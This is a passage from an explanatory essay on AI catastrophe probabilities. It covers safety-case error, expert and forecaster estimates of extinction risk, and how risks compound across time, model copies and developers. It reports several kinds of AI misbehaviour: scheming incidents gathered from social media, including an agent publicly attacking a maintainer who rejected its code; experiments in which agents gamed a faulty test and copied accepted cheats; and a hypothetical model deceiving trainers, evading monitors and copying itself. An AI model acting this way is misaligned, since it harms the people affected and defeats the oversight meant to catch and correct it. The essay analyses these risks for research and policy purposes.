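Incidents outside the laboratory avoid the problem of artificial tests. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs searched posts on X for cases of AI systems scheming, meaning that they covertly pursued goals their developers or users did not intend, and for related behaviour such as ignoring instructions. They collected 3.39 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026, each with an image or a link to a conversation. One language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420, and a stronger one scored the evidence in the rest from 0 to 9. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents that scored 5 or more.

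The monthly count rose from 65 to 319, while the number of posts that passed the initial screening rose only 1.7-fold. In the highest-scoring incident, an agent published a blog post attacking the maintainer of a widely used software library after he rejected the agent's code. None of the incidents was catastrophic. The most harmful ones, such as deleted databases, could also have been due to incompetence, since misunderstanding an instruction can do as much damage as defying it.

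To turn the 698 incidents into a frequency, Shaffer Shane and colleagues would need to know how many times AI systems could have schemed and did not, a figure they say they do not have. If people's use of agents grew fivefold over those five months, the rate per use barely changed. Users may also have become quicker to post what they saw. The Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK government funds, later counted more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the June figure, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). That would put June well below the 319 of February and March, so the reported numbers have not simply risen with the models' capability.

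Volcanologists estimate the rate of super-eruptions partly from smaller eruptions, but the incident counts can't be used in the same way to estimate the rate of AI disasters. The counts fall as the score rises, with 516 incidents scoring 5, 152 scoring 6, 29 scoring 7 and one scoring 8, but the score mainly reflects how strong the evidence is that scheming took place. Even with a proper scale of harm, the method would work only if small and large incidents shared a mechanism. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that severity depends on what people entrust to agents, and that the same tendencies would do much more damage in critical infrastructure than in someone's files. A system capable of escaping control permanently might also hide its behaviour from the users whose posts make up the record.

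Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* distinguishes three categories of increasing severity, which are deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. An agent that deletes files until its user closes the program belongs at the lower end of this scale. Nobody has a count of events at the upper end.

### Trinity and the Large Hadron Collider

Physicists have twice had to judge whether an experiment could destroy the world when the main unknown was a fixed fact about nature. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, Manhattan Project scientists considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Edward Teller had suggested in 1942 that the heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which might release enough energy for the reaction to spread. Hans Bethe calculated that the reaction would die out because hot air would lose energy faster than fusion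 supplied it. Teller and two colleagues reached the same conclusion in a 1946 report.

Whether a bomb of that kind could ignite the air did not vary from one test to the next, so either every such test would ignite it or none would. A probability of ignition could therefore only be a credence, and one test was enough to answer the question for later bombs like it.

The second case concerned particle accelerators, chiefly the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. Critics feared that collisions might create a black hole, or a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into strange matter too. Collisions vary, so there could be some chance of producing a dangerous object in a given year, but only if the laws of physics allow one to exist.

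Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been striking the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often at higher energies than any accelerator reaches, without destroying them. One analysis used this kind of evidence to put the probability of a strange-matter disaster at RHIC below 2 in a billion per year.

In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg asked how much to trust such a small probability. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the probability the calculation produced. Five years after RHIC started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in its safety case. Observers can exist only where their planet has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected estimate was even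 lower, below one in a trillion per year, but it depended on new assumptions that could also be wrong.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord and colleagues put this doubt into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. The total-probability formula used earlier for the two coins then applies, with the soundness of the argument as the unknown state:

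P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe given that its argument is sound.

Suppose a report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The reader's total probability of catastrophe is then about one in a million, or a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, because the case where the argument is sound contributes only about one in a billion.

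A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all received the scrutiny that the leading ones do. They also cite the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, where the stakes were high and the physics well developed. The device's designers at Los Alamos expected it to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy.

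For the LHC, the team worked backwards from a tolerable risk. The world's population was then about 6.5 billion, so limiting expected deaths to 1,000 would require a probability of catastrophe of at most 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw in the safety argument was 1 in 10,000, the probability of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. The team found no good reason to be confident that it was that low.

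That last probability is the weak point of the method. Readers who find a flaw in an argument for safety are left with whatever they would have believed without the argument, since the flaw isn't itself evidence of danger. Someone who already thought planet-eating black holes absurd could put P(X | not A) far below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues admit that this term is the hardest to estimate, but they argue that whoever wants to run the experiment must justify a very low value. They also reject the complaint that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, because nobody knows of a way for a pencil to destroy the world, and so holding on to it seems just as dangerous.

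For AI, the correction matters most when an argument gives a low probability. Suppose a developer argues that its model has a 1 in 100,000 probability of escaping control this year. If there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, and the probability of escape in that case is 2%, the total probability is about 0.1%, a hundred times the developer's figure. If the argument had given 10%, the same doubts would change the total only to 9.6%.

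Testing more random outputs may not reduce the total probability much. Ten times as many queries might justify lowering the 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, but the total would still be about 0.1%, because nearly all of it comes from the chance that the developer has misjudged a fixed fact, such as what the model is aiming at. To reduce that part, the developer needs a separate argument that could hold even if the first failed. In the main safety analysis for the LHC, physicists gave several such arguments about black holes. They argued that black holes would evaporate, that any which did not would keep an electric charge and so would already have shown up in the effects of cosmic rays, and that even stable, neutral ones that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. AI developers can also combine arguments, for instance that a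 model has no harmful aims and that monitors would catch it if it did. But a model capable enough to hide its aims from testers may also be able to evade the monitors, so both arguments could fail together. Developers also lack evidence comparable to the cosmic-ray record, because nobody has observed earlier civilisations building such systems.

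## What a single stated probability says

In September 2026 Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the probability that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The same month Paul Christiano, a researcher at Anthropic, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Readers need to know what kind of probability Nanda's figure is before they compare it with other people's, even though a number looks easier to compare than a phrase like Christiano's.

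The 10% in "there is a 10% probability of AI loss of control this century" could be a chance, a credence or an expected chance. An expected chance is a weighted average of possible chances, like the 62.5% for the unknown coin.

### Three readings of 10%

As a statement of chance, the sentence means that 10% of histories relevantly similar to ours end in loss of control. This is a claim about the world, so it is false if the real frequency is 2%, however good the speaker's reasons were. If one person says 1% and another says 30%, at most one of them is right.

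Repetition can settle a dispute like this. Price (2023) recounts in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure on each space shuttle launch, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttles flew 135 times, and two flights ended in disaster. If the managers had met their target, the probability of two or more losses would have been about one in a million, compared with 39% on the engineers' estimate.

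This century will happen only once, so it can't produce a record like the shuttle's. The chance may also be far from 10%. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) suggests that some questions about AI have almost no aleatory uncertainty, because a clever enough forecaster who understood the technology and the economics could work out nearly everything. If loss of control is such a question, its chance is already close to 0 or 1, and the sentence is false as a statement of chance even if 10% was the most reasonable thing to believe.

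Interpreted as a credence, a stated 10% probability of losing control of AI is a report of the odds the speaker considers fair, so the speaker would pay up to $10 for a ticket worth $100 if loss of control happens. The report is false only if the speaker doesn't hold that credence. The credence can still be a bad judgement, for instance if it conflicts with the speaker's other credences or ignores evidence.

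On this reading, the people who say 1% and 30% may both be reporting accurately, but they still disagree, because they would take opposite sides of a bet. If a ticket paying $100 in the event of loss of control were priced at $10, the person at 30% would expect to gain $20 by buying it, and the person at 1% would expect to gain $9 by selling it. The bet is hypothetical, since a buyer who won might have no way to collect. The outcome would also test the two estimates unevenly, because the person at 30% gives loss of control 30 times as much probability as the other does, while the person at 1% gives its not happening only 1.4 times as much (0.99 / 0.70).

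Read as an expected chance, the 10% can go wrong in two places. The speaker may have misjudged how likely each state of the world is, or the chance of loss of control in one of those states. Suppose three forecasters agree that loss of control can't happen if alignment is easy:

| Forecaster | Credence that alignment is hard | Chance of loss of control if it is hard | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|
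| Ana | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Ben | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Chloe | 50% | 2% | 1% |

Ben and Chloe give the same number today, but for almost entirely different reasons. Ben disagrees with Ana about alignment, while Chloe roughly agrees with her but expects people to notice the trouble and stop in time. If researchers established that alignment is hard, Ana and Ben would both say 50%, while Chloe would say 2%.

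### What a known chance requires of a credence

In 1980 the philosopher David Lewis proposed a rule that connects these readings and called it the Principal Principle. Someone who knows the chance of an event should have a credence equal to that chance:

credence(A | the chance of A is x, and E) = x

E stands for the person's other evidence, which must be "admissible", meaning that it bears on A only by bearing on the chance of A. Records of earlier tosses are admissible evidence about the next toss of a coin, but a glimpse of the coin after it has landed is not. Someone who has seen tails should not keep a credence of one half in heads just because the coin was fair.

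A person who doesn't know the chance can apply Lewis's rule to each possible value and average the results, weighting each by how likely they think that value is. This gives the total-probability formula used for the two coins. If they follow the rule and have only admissible evidence, their credence therefore equals the expected chance, which also shows how they arrived at it. But the rule doesn't supply the weights. Ana can use it to work out what to believe if the chance is 50%, but she has to decide for herself how likely it is that alignment is hard.

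The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti thought there were no objective chances to know. He declared that "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST" and compared belief in objective probability to belief in fairies and witches. Fowlie (2026) takes up part of this view in *It's all in your head*, a paper on probability arguments in physics. Fowlie imagines a computer program that prints either 1 or 0. The program may be calculating the 10,000th binary digit of pi or drawing on a source of random noise. The user can't foresee the output either way, and Fowlie argues that in both cases a probability for it expresses the user's degree of belief.

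De Finetti could still explain why people talk as if chances were real. Suppose the user considers the program's runs exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a series depends on how many 1s it contains but not on their order. De Finetti proved that, for an unlimited series of such runs, the user's credences must work exactly as if every run had the same unknown chance of printing 1 and the user had spread credence over its possible values. If the user knows only that the long-run frequency of 1s is f, then, as Fowlie notes, the user's credence in a 1 on the next run must equal f. Lewis's principle gives the same result, but de Finetti reaches it without assuming that chance is a real property of the program.

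For de Finetti, the sentence about AI can only express a credence, and an "expected chance" is shorthand for how the speaker would revise that credence after seeing more outcomes. This works well for coins and might work for repeated training runs of one method, which a developer could reasonably treat as exchangeable. It doesn't fit the century as a whole, because there is no series of similar centuries.

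If someone is 90% sure that a particular radium atom will decay tomorrow, most physicists would say that this person is wrong about the atom. De Finetti could say only that the credence clashes with observed decay frequencies. This limitation matters little for loss of control, because neither side has frequencies to appeal to.

### Where the published numbers come from

Toby Ord gave the best-known single estimate in the 2020 book *The Precipice*, which puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century at one in ten. In an interview that year, Ord split this figure into a 50% probability that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% probability that, if they do, humanity fails to stay in charge of its future. The one-in-ten figure is Ord's credence, partly broken down as an expected chance. The 20% still combines ignorance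 of how hard alignment is with whatever chance would remain if Ord knew.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists other individuals' estimates, which range from under 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. They aren't all estimates of the same event. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains, some people use "doom" for literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or loss of control over society.

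The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was a more systematic attempt. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting events such as elections and wars. They spent four months forecasting and deliberating in four stages (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give the results for extinction caused by AI by 2100. The median AI expert said 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less.

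These are credences, but they may not always be the forecasters' own. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they rewarded forecasters for predicting one another's answers, hoping that this would draw out honest and careful estimates. But a forecaster who cared only about the reward would report a guess about other people's credences.

The institute also surveyed the public, and the results cast doubt on whether everyone who gives a number has a credence at all. When the survey asked for a percentage, the median answer for extinction caused by AI was 2%. A follow-up gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* attributes this to anchoring,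 people's tendency when unsure to guess close to a number they have just had in mind. Someone with settled betting odds would give the same answer in either format. The test involved members of the public, so it doesn't show that superforecasters' answers would change as much.

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked people who publish at leading AI conferences how likely it was that advances in AI would one day wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority with very high answers pulled up the mean, so both figures fairly describe the group, though neither has to match any one researcher's credence.

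The wording of the question also affected the answers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the median was 10% in a version that named human inability to control AI as the cause. A catastrophe with that cause can't be more probable than the same catastrophe from any AI-related cause, so a group of careful bettors should not have given the narrower question the higher median. Different people answered each version, so no individual necessarily made this mistake. In the journal article on the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave outcomes as bad as extinction at least a 10% chance.

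The answer depends even more on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people at a Harvard event on the subject, asked a similar question before it began, gave a mean answer of 50.5%. Most of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

The newest large survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, comes closest to giving an expected chance. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked its panel how likely AI was to cause, by 2100, a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Panel members answered separately for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. The median expert gave 2% for the slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and 10% for the rapid one, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Someone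 who accepted both figures, and thought these two scenarios were equally likely and the only possibilities, should say 6% overall. That person would also know to raise the 6% if progress turned out fast and lower it if progress turned out slow. The question doesn't isolate loss of control, though, since AI could also cause mass deaths while obeying someone's orders.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives no overall probability for loss of control. It reports that some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough to deserve attention because the harm would be so severe. This avoids false precision, but one reader could take "likely enough" to mean 10% and another 0.1%.

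### The argument against using these numbers in policy

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on any of these estimates, though not to forecasting as research or as a help to companies. If a government bans the open release of AI models, for example, it owes a justification to the people the ban harms. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that "experts say 10%" isn't a justification unless the experts can explain the 10%. They see three ways a forecaster could explain such a number.

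One way to estimate a probability is by induction from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the result might change by 20% or so with the choice of comparison group. For AI, forecasters have tried using extinctions of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparison groups. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a uniquely correct comparison group, and that AI differs from car accidents only in degree. But they argue that the difference is very large, because none of these groups contains evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

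A forecaster could also deduce the number from a theory. This partly works for asteroids, where physics connects the size of an object to the damage it does. No comparable theory covers technical progress and governance. Forecasters can split the event into steps and multiply their probabilities, as Ord did, but each probability is a judgement, and forecasters can make large errors about how the steps are related. titotal recalls that in 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. A candidate who survives the early stages is probably strong enough to survive the later ones too, so the true figure was much higher.

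That leaves subjective judgement, which a forecaster might support with a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such records can't reveal skill at estimating very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. The events' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the forecasters answer different sets of questions. It would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead on the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened.

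The number of questions needed depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answered the same questions, luck would affect them almost equally, and the same assumptions give about 100,000 questions. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Larger errors take fewer questions to detect. For example, a forecaster who gives 30% to each of ten unrelated events implies only a 3% chance that none of them will happen. Scoring is therefore a serious problem for distinguishing 1% from 0.01%, but much less of one for distinguishing 30% from 1%. In both cases, it is harder to find even ten events that resemble losing control of AI and whose outcomes will be known soon.

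Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also pushes estimates up, because a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens can never recover. Not knowing the chance of an event is no reason to put it near 5%. In titotal's example of this related error, someone who knows nothing about supervolcanoes says 5% for an eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years so as not to sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 0.007%.

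### Replies from forecasters and from decision-making

Forecasters who defend stating probabilities reply that people who refuse to give numbers still make predictions, only in vaguer terms. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, recommend policies that would help even if the risk were "negligible", and say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Without numbers, a reader can't tell how small "negligible" is or how much the risk would increase. But numbers don't remove all the confusion. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%, which astonished people who found 15% terrifying.

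Defenders also say that changes in an estimate are informative even if its level is doubtful. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% by 11 February 2022, while newspapers were still publishing articles that said it wouldn't. The invasion began on 24 February, so the rise gave anyone watching the site a useful warning. But that question had a clear answer within weeks, and forecasters had years of earlier geopolitical questions to practise on.

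A different reply starts from the fact that governments have to do something. Price argues that rough probabilities drawn from experts are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is simply one of the options. Suppose that a precaution costs $10 billion and would halve the probability p of a catastrophe worth $100 trillion in damage. Judged by expected cost, it is worth taking if

p × 0.5 × $100 trillion > $10 billion

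which means if p is above 0.02%. A government that turns it down as too expensive is acting as though p were lower than that, whether or not anyone in the government has named a figure.

A decision implies only that p lies on one side of a threshold, and often a government needs to know only which side. The tournament's superforecasters and AI experts would both favour the $10 billion precaution, since their medians of 0.38% and 3% are far above the threshold of 0.02%. If the precaution cost $1 trillion, the threshold would be 2%, and only the AI experts would favour it. The dispute over numbers therefore matters most for expensive measures, where Narayanan and Kapoor most oppose using forecasts.

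Critics of the expected-cost argument object that if the loss is human extinction, and one counts everybody who might ever have lived, even a minute probability would justify almost any sacrifice. Price concedes that a rule with this result would be useless, but says the problem doesn't arise for AI because experts give probabilities that are far from tiny. This defence relies on the disputed estimates. A government could also decline a precaution because it can't justify the cost to the public, without holding any view about the probability. Price's reply does show that refusing to use a number has consequences, as any other choice does, but it doesn't make the available numbers more accurate. Some theorists would replace the single number with a pair, called belief and plausibility.

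### How AI forecasts have scored

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark results, because these resolve quickly enough to measure forecasters' skill. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of such forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

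Some of the errors were very large. In a December 2024 AI Impacts survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027. Todd had also expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate, as most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds none.

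Forecasts over shorter periods were also better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. But the median forecast on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was about 20 percentage points too low.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if anyone's estimates of AI risk deserved weight, it should be the superforecasters' lower ones, because people trained in forecasting tend to beat specialists. This record weakens that argument, since the specialists predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters did. That gives some reason to re-examine the superforecasters' 0.38% from the tournament, at least where it depended on expecting slow progress. It doesn't show that the experts' 3% is right, because someone who predicts AI's abilities well may still be bad at predicting whether people will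 keep control of it.

The record supports their doubts about whether forecasting skill carries over from one kind of question to another. Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitics but still forecast poorly here. AI systems now match the best human forecasters on traditional questions. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how much this success declines on other kinds of questions.

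Todd's explanation for the misses is that in early 2025 it was unclear whether progress would continue at the faster rate that began in 2024 or return to the older trend, and many of the forecasts fell about halfway between the two. Each of those forecasts was an expected value that matched neither possible outcome. Progress stayed on the faster trend, so they were too low on one benchmark after another. These misses aren't independent evidence of bad judgement, because many of them resulted from the same unknown, just as every toss of the coin from the drawer depends on the same unknown bias.

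Risk estimates that depend on the speed of progress should have changed as that speed became known. A member of the institute's 2026 panel who accepted the median answers and has since become more confident that progress will be rapid should now put the risk closer to 10% than to 2%. Milestones can test the probability that person gave to rapid progress, but none of the forecasts Todd scored tests the 10%.

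## How chance and ignorance combine over time and across systems

Most published estimates cover many decades and every AI system in the world, but developers and regulators make decisions about particular systems, often for a few months at a time. People usually multiply probabilities to convert estimates from one scale to the other. How they should do this depends on whether each probability reflects chance or ignorance, and on whether outcomes in different periods or systems share a cause.

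### A 5% monthly risk

Suppose that running a certain AI system for one month has a 5% probability of destroying the world. The probability of surviving the month is 0.95, so the probability of surviving 60 months might seem to be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, which would make disaster within five years about 95% likely. One writer on AI risk made this argument and later withdrew it, surprised that nobody had objected.

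The calculation treats each month as an independent risk. But someone might say 5% because they think there is a 5% probability that the system is the kind that destroys the world immediately and a 95% probability that it is completely safe. That person should give the same 5% for five years or for fifty.

A real estimate is likely to contain something of both. Take a forecaster who has a 4% credence that the system is immediately fatal and a 96% credence that it carries a constant 1.04% chance of disaster each month. The probability of disaster in the first month is again 5%:

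0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0104 ≈ 0.05

Over 60 months it is about 49%:

0.04 + 0.96 × (1 − 0.9896⁶⁰) ≈ 0.49

The table compares these three cases with a fourth, in which the monthly chance is constant but could equally well be 1% or 9%.

| What the 5% consists of | 1 month | 12 months | 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known 5% chance every month | 5% | 46% | 95% |
| A constant monthly chance, equally likely to be 1% or 9% | 5% | 40% | 72% |
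| 4% credence in immediate disaster, otherwise a 1.04% chance every month | 5% | 15% | 49% |
| 5% credence in immediate disaster, otherwise no danger | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The cases differ in their hazard rate, which is the probability that the event happens in the next unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. With a known 5% chance, the hazard rate stays at 5% forever. In the bottom row, it falls to zero after one month, because a system that was going to destroy the world immediately would have done so by then.

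If two people agree on the probability of losing control of AI within one month, and both think the monthly chance is constant, the one who is unsure what that chance is must give a lower probability of losing control over any longer period. Suppose one person knows the chance is 5%, and the other thinks it is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. For the first, the probability of two safe months is 0.95², or 0.9025. For the second, it is the average of 0.99² and 0.91², or 0.9041. The difference of 0.0016 equals the variance of the unknown chance, and the gap between the two probabilities widens over the following months.

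Ignorance can also raise a long-run estimate of the risk. Someone who is certain that the danger is settled when the system is switched on might put the chance of losing control over five years at 5%. If they then gave a 10% probability to the view that there is an independent 5% chance every month, their five-year estimate would rise to about 14%.

### Why independence matters

The writer who withdrew the argument concluded that risks compound only when they come from chance. Readers replied that compounding depends instead on whether the trials are independent.

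Some chances do not compound. A training method might produce a dangerous model in 5% of runs, purely by luck. Using the model from any one run for ten years or on a thousand machines doesn't raise the chance that it is dangerous. Engineers who maintain computer systems see a milder form of this, since new hardware or software is most likely to fail soon after they turn it on.

Risk that comes from ignorance can accumulate with repeated use. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same question, and 1% of possible questions would make it do something harmful, but nobody knows which ones. A user who asks 100 unrelated questions then has a 63% probability of asking at least one of the harmful ones, because choosing questions without knowing which are harmful has the same effect as choosing them at random.

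De Finetti's theorem on exchangeable trials covers all the cases in the table. For a forecaster who treats the months as exchangeable, with the same unknown chance p of disaster in each, the probability of n safe months is

P(n safe months) = Σ credence(p) × (1 − p)ⁿ

summed over the possible values of p. Independence is the special case in which all the credence is on one value. The forecaster with the mixed estimate puts 4% on p = 1 and 96% on p = 0.0104. Since a disaster that destroys the world can happen only once, the theorem applies to an imagined series that would carry on regardless.

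Treating months as exchangeable is reasonable for one model in steady use. It is much less reasonable for AI in general over several years, because later systems will be more capable and people will entrust more to them.

One reader therefore advised against starting from a monthly rate, because they thought people have better intuitions about whether a system will ever become dangerous while it is in use. The writer answered that some decisions still need a rate. A company might want to run a risky system only briefly, and if most of the danger lies far in the future, there is time to prepare for it. A rate helps with such decisions as long as it can change over time.

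### Many copies and many developers

How much the risk grows with the number of systems depends on whether they fail independently. All copies of a model have the same weights. If there is a 5% probability that those weights contain a harmful aim that any copy would act on at once, the probability of disaster is 5% whether a company runs one copy or a hundred. If each copy instead had its own independent 5% chance of going wrong, the probability of at least one failure among a hundred copies would be 99.4%.

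Different developers fall somewhere between these cases. In the earlier example, a training run had a 20.5% probability of producing a model with a hidden harmful aim. That figure was the average of two probabilities, 1% if alignment was easy and 40% if it was hard. Suppose ten developers each make one run with similar methods.

| Outcome of ten runs | If the runs were independent at 20.5% | If all depend on how hard alignment is |
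|---|---|---|
| At least one model has a hidden aim | 90% | 54% |
| All ten models have a hidden aim | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 19,000 |

The shared unknown makes it less likely that at least one developer will fail, but about 400 times more likely that they all will. Which of these probabilities matters depends on how a disaster would happen. If one escaped system is enough to cause it, assuming that developers fail independently overstates the risk. If the world could survive one bad system as long as other developers had trustworthy ones to use against it, the same assumption greatly understates the risk.

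If AI developers used unrelated methods, a single mistaken idea about training could not cause every model to fail, but there would be more separate ways for at least one developer to fail.

### Safeguards with a common weakness

When a developer uses several safeguards, the danger is that all of them fail. Suppose a developer trains a model to have good aims, monitors its behaviour and has a procedure for shutting it down, and each of these safeguards has a 10% probability of failing. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.1³, or one in a thousand.

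Now suppose there is a 2% probability that the model is capable enough to deceive its trainers, evade the monitor and copy itself elsewhere before anyone shuts it down. Each safeguard still has a 10% probability of failing overall, and the remaining failures are independent. The probability that all three fail is then about 2%, twenty times the 0.1% it would be if all failures were independent. Testing any one safeguard would not reveal the difference, because its own failure probability is unchanged.

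Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Adding another layer, the usual remedy, does little against it. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would reduce the probability of total failure only from 2.05% to 2.00%, whereas an independent one would reduce it tenfold. One safeguard that still worked against a highly capable, deceptive model would help more than several that did not.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

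Systems can also fail together because one failure causes the next. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 AI agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault.

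Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Others worked in teams and could read their teammates' code, which was labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Part of that gap could have a common cause, since some problems are easier to cheat on than others. That can't explain the results of experiments in which Vaid planted the record. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated from 9% to 86%. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats still cheated.

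Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

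As a rough calculation, if four agents each cheated independently 7% of the time, all four would cheat in about 1 case in 42,000. If instead the first agent cheated 7% of the time and each later agent copied the cheating it saw 94% of the time, all four would cheat in about 1 case in 17. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal this difference.

Contagion and a shared flaw may produce the same joint failure rate, but their remedies differ. Hiding agents' work from one another would stop them from copying each other, but it wouldn't remove a harmful aim already present in every copy's weights. Using different models might help with either problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid cautions, though, that in another team's experiments an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

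These were programming tasks, and cheating on a faulty test is far less serious than loss of control. The spread also had limits. All 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on the next problem. In another experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem 70% of the time if they were still in the same conversation. Fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% rate among agents that had begun with an empty record.

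### Four ways to survive

Several attempts to calculate a probability of AI catastrophe multiply the probabilities of a series of steps, so they have to account for dependence between the steps too. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) starts with four ways humanity could survive. Technical barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (technical plateau), or humanity might ban the research (cultural plateau). If powerful systems arrive anyway, their goals might keep them from destroying humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (oversight).

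Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail:

P(doom) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(ban fails | no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails | no plateau of either kind) × P(oversight fails | all the others fail)

"Doom" here covers extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, over a few thousand years. It excludes a future in which AI systems rule but leave people a good deal of freedom, so it is narrower than loss of control.

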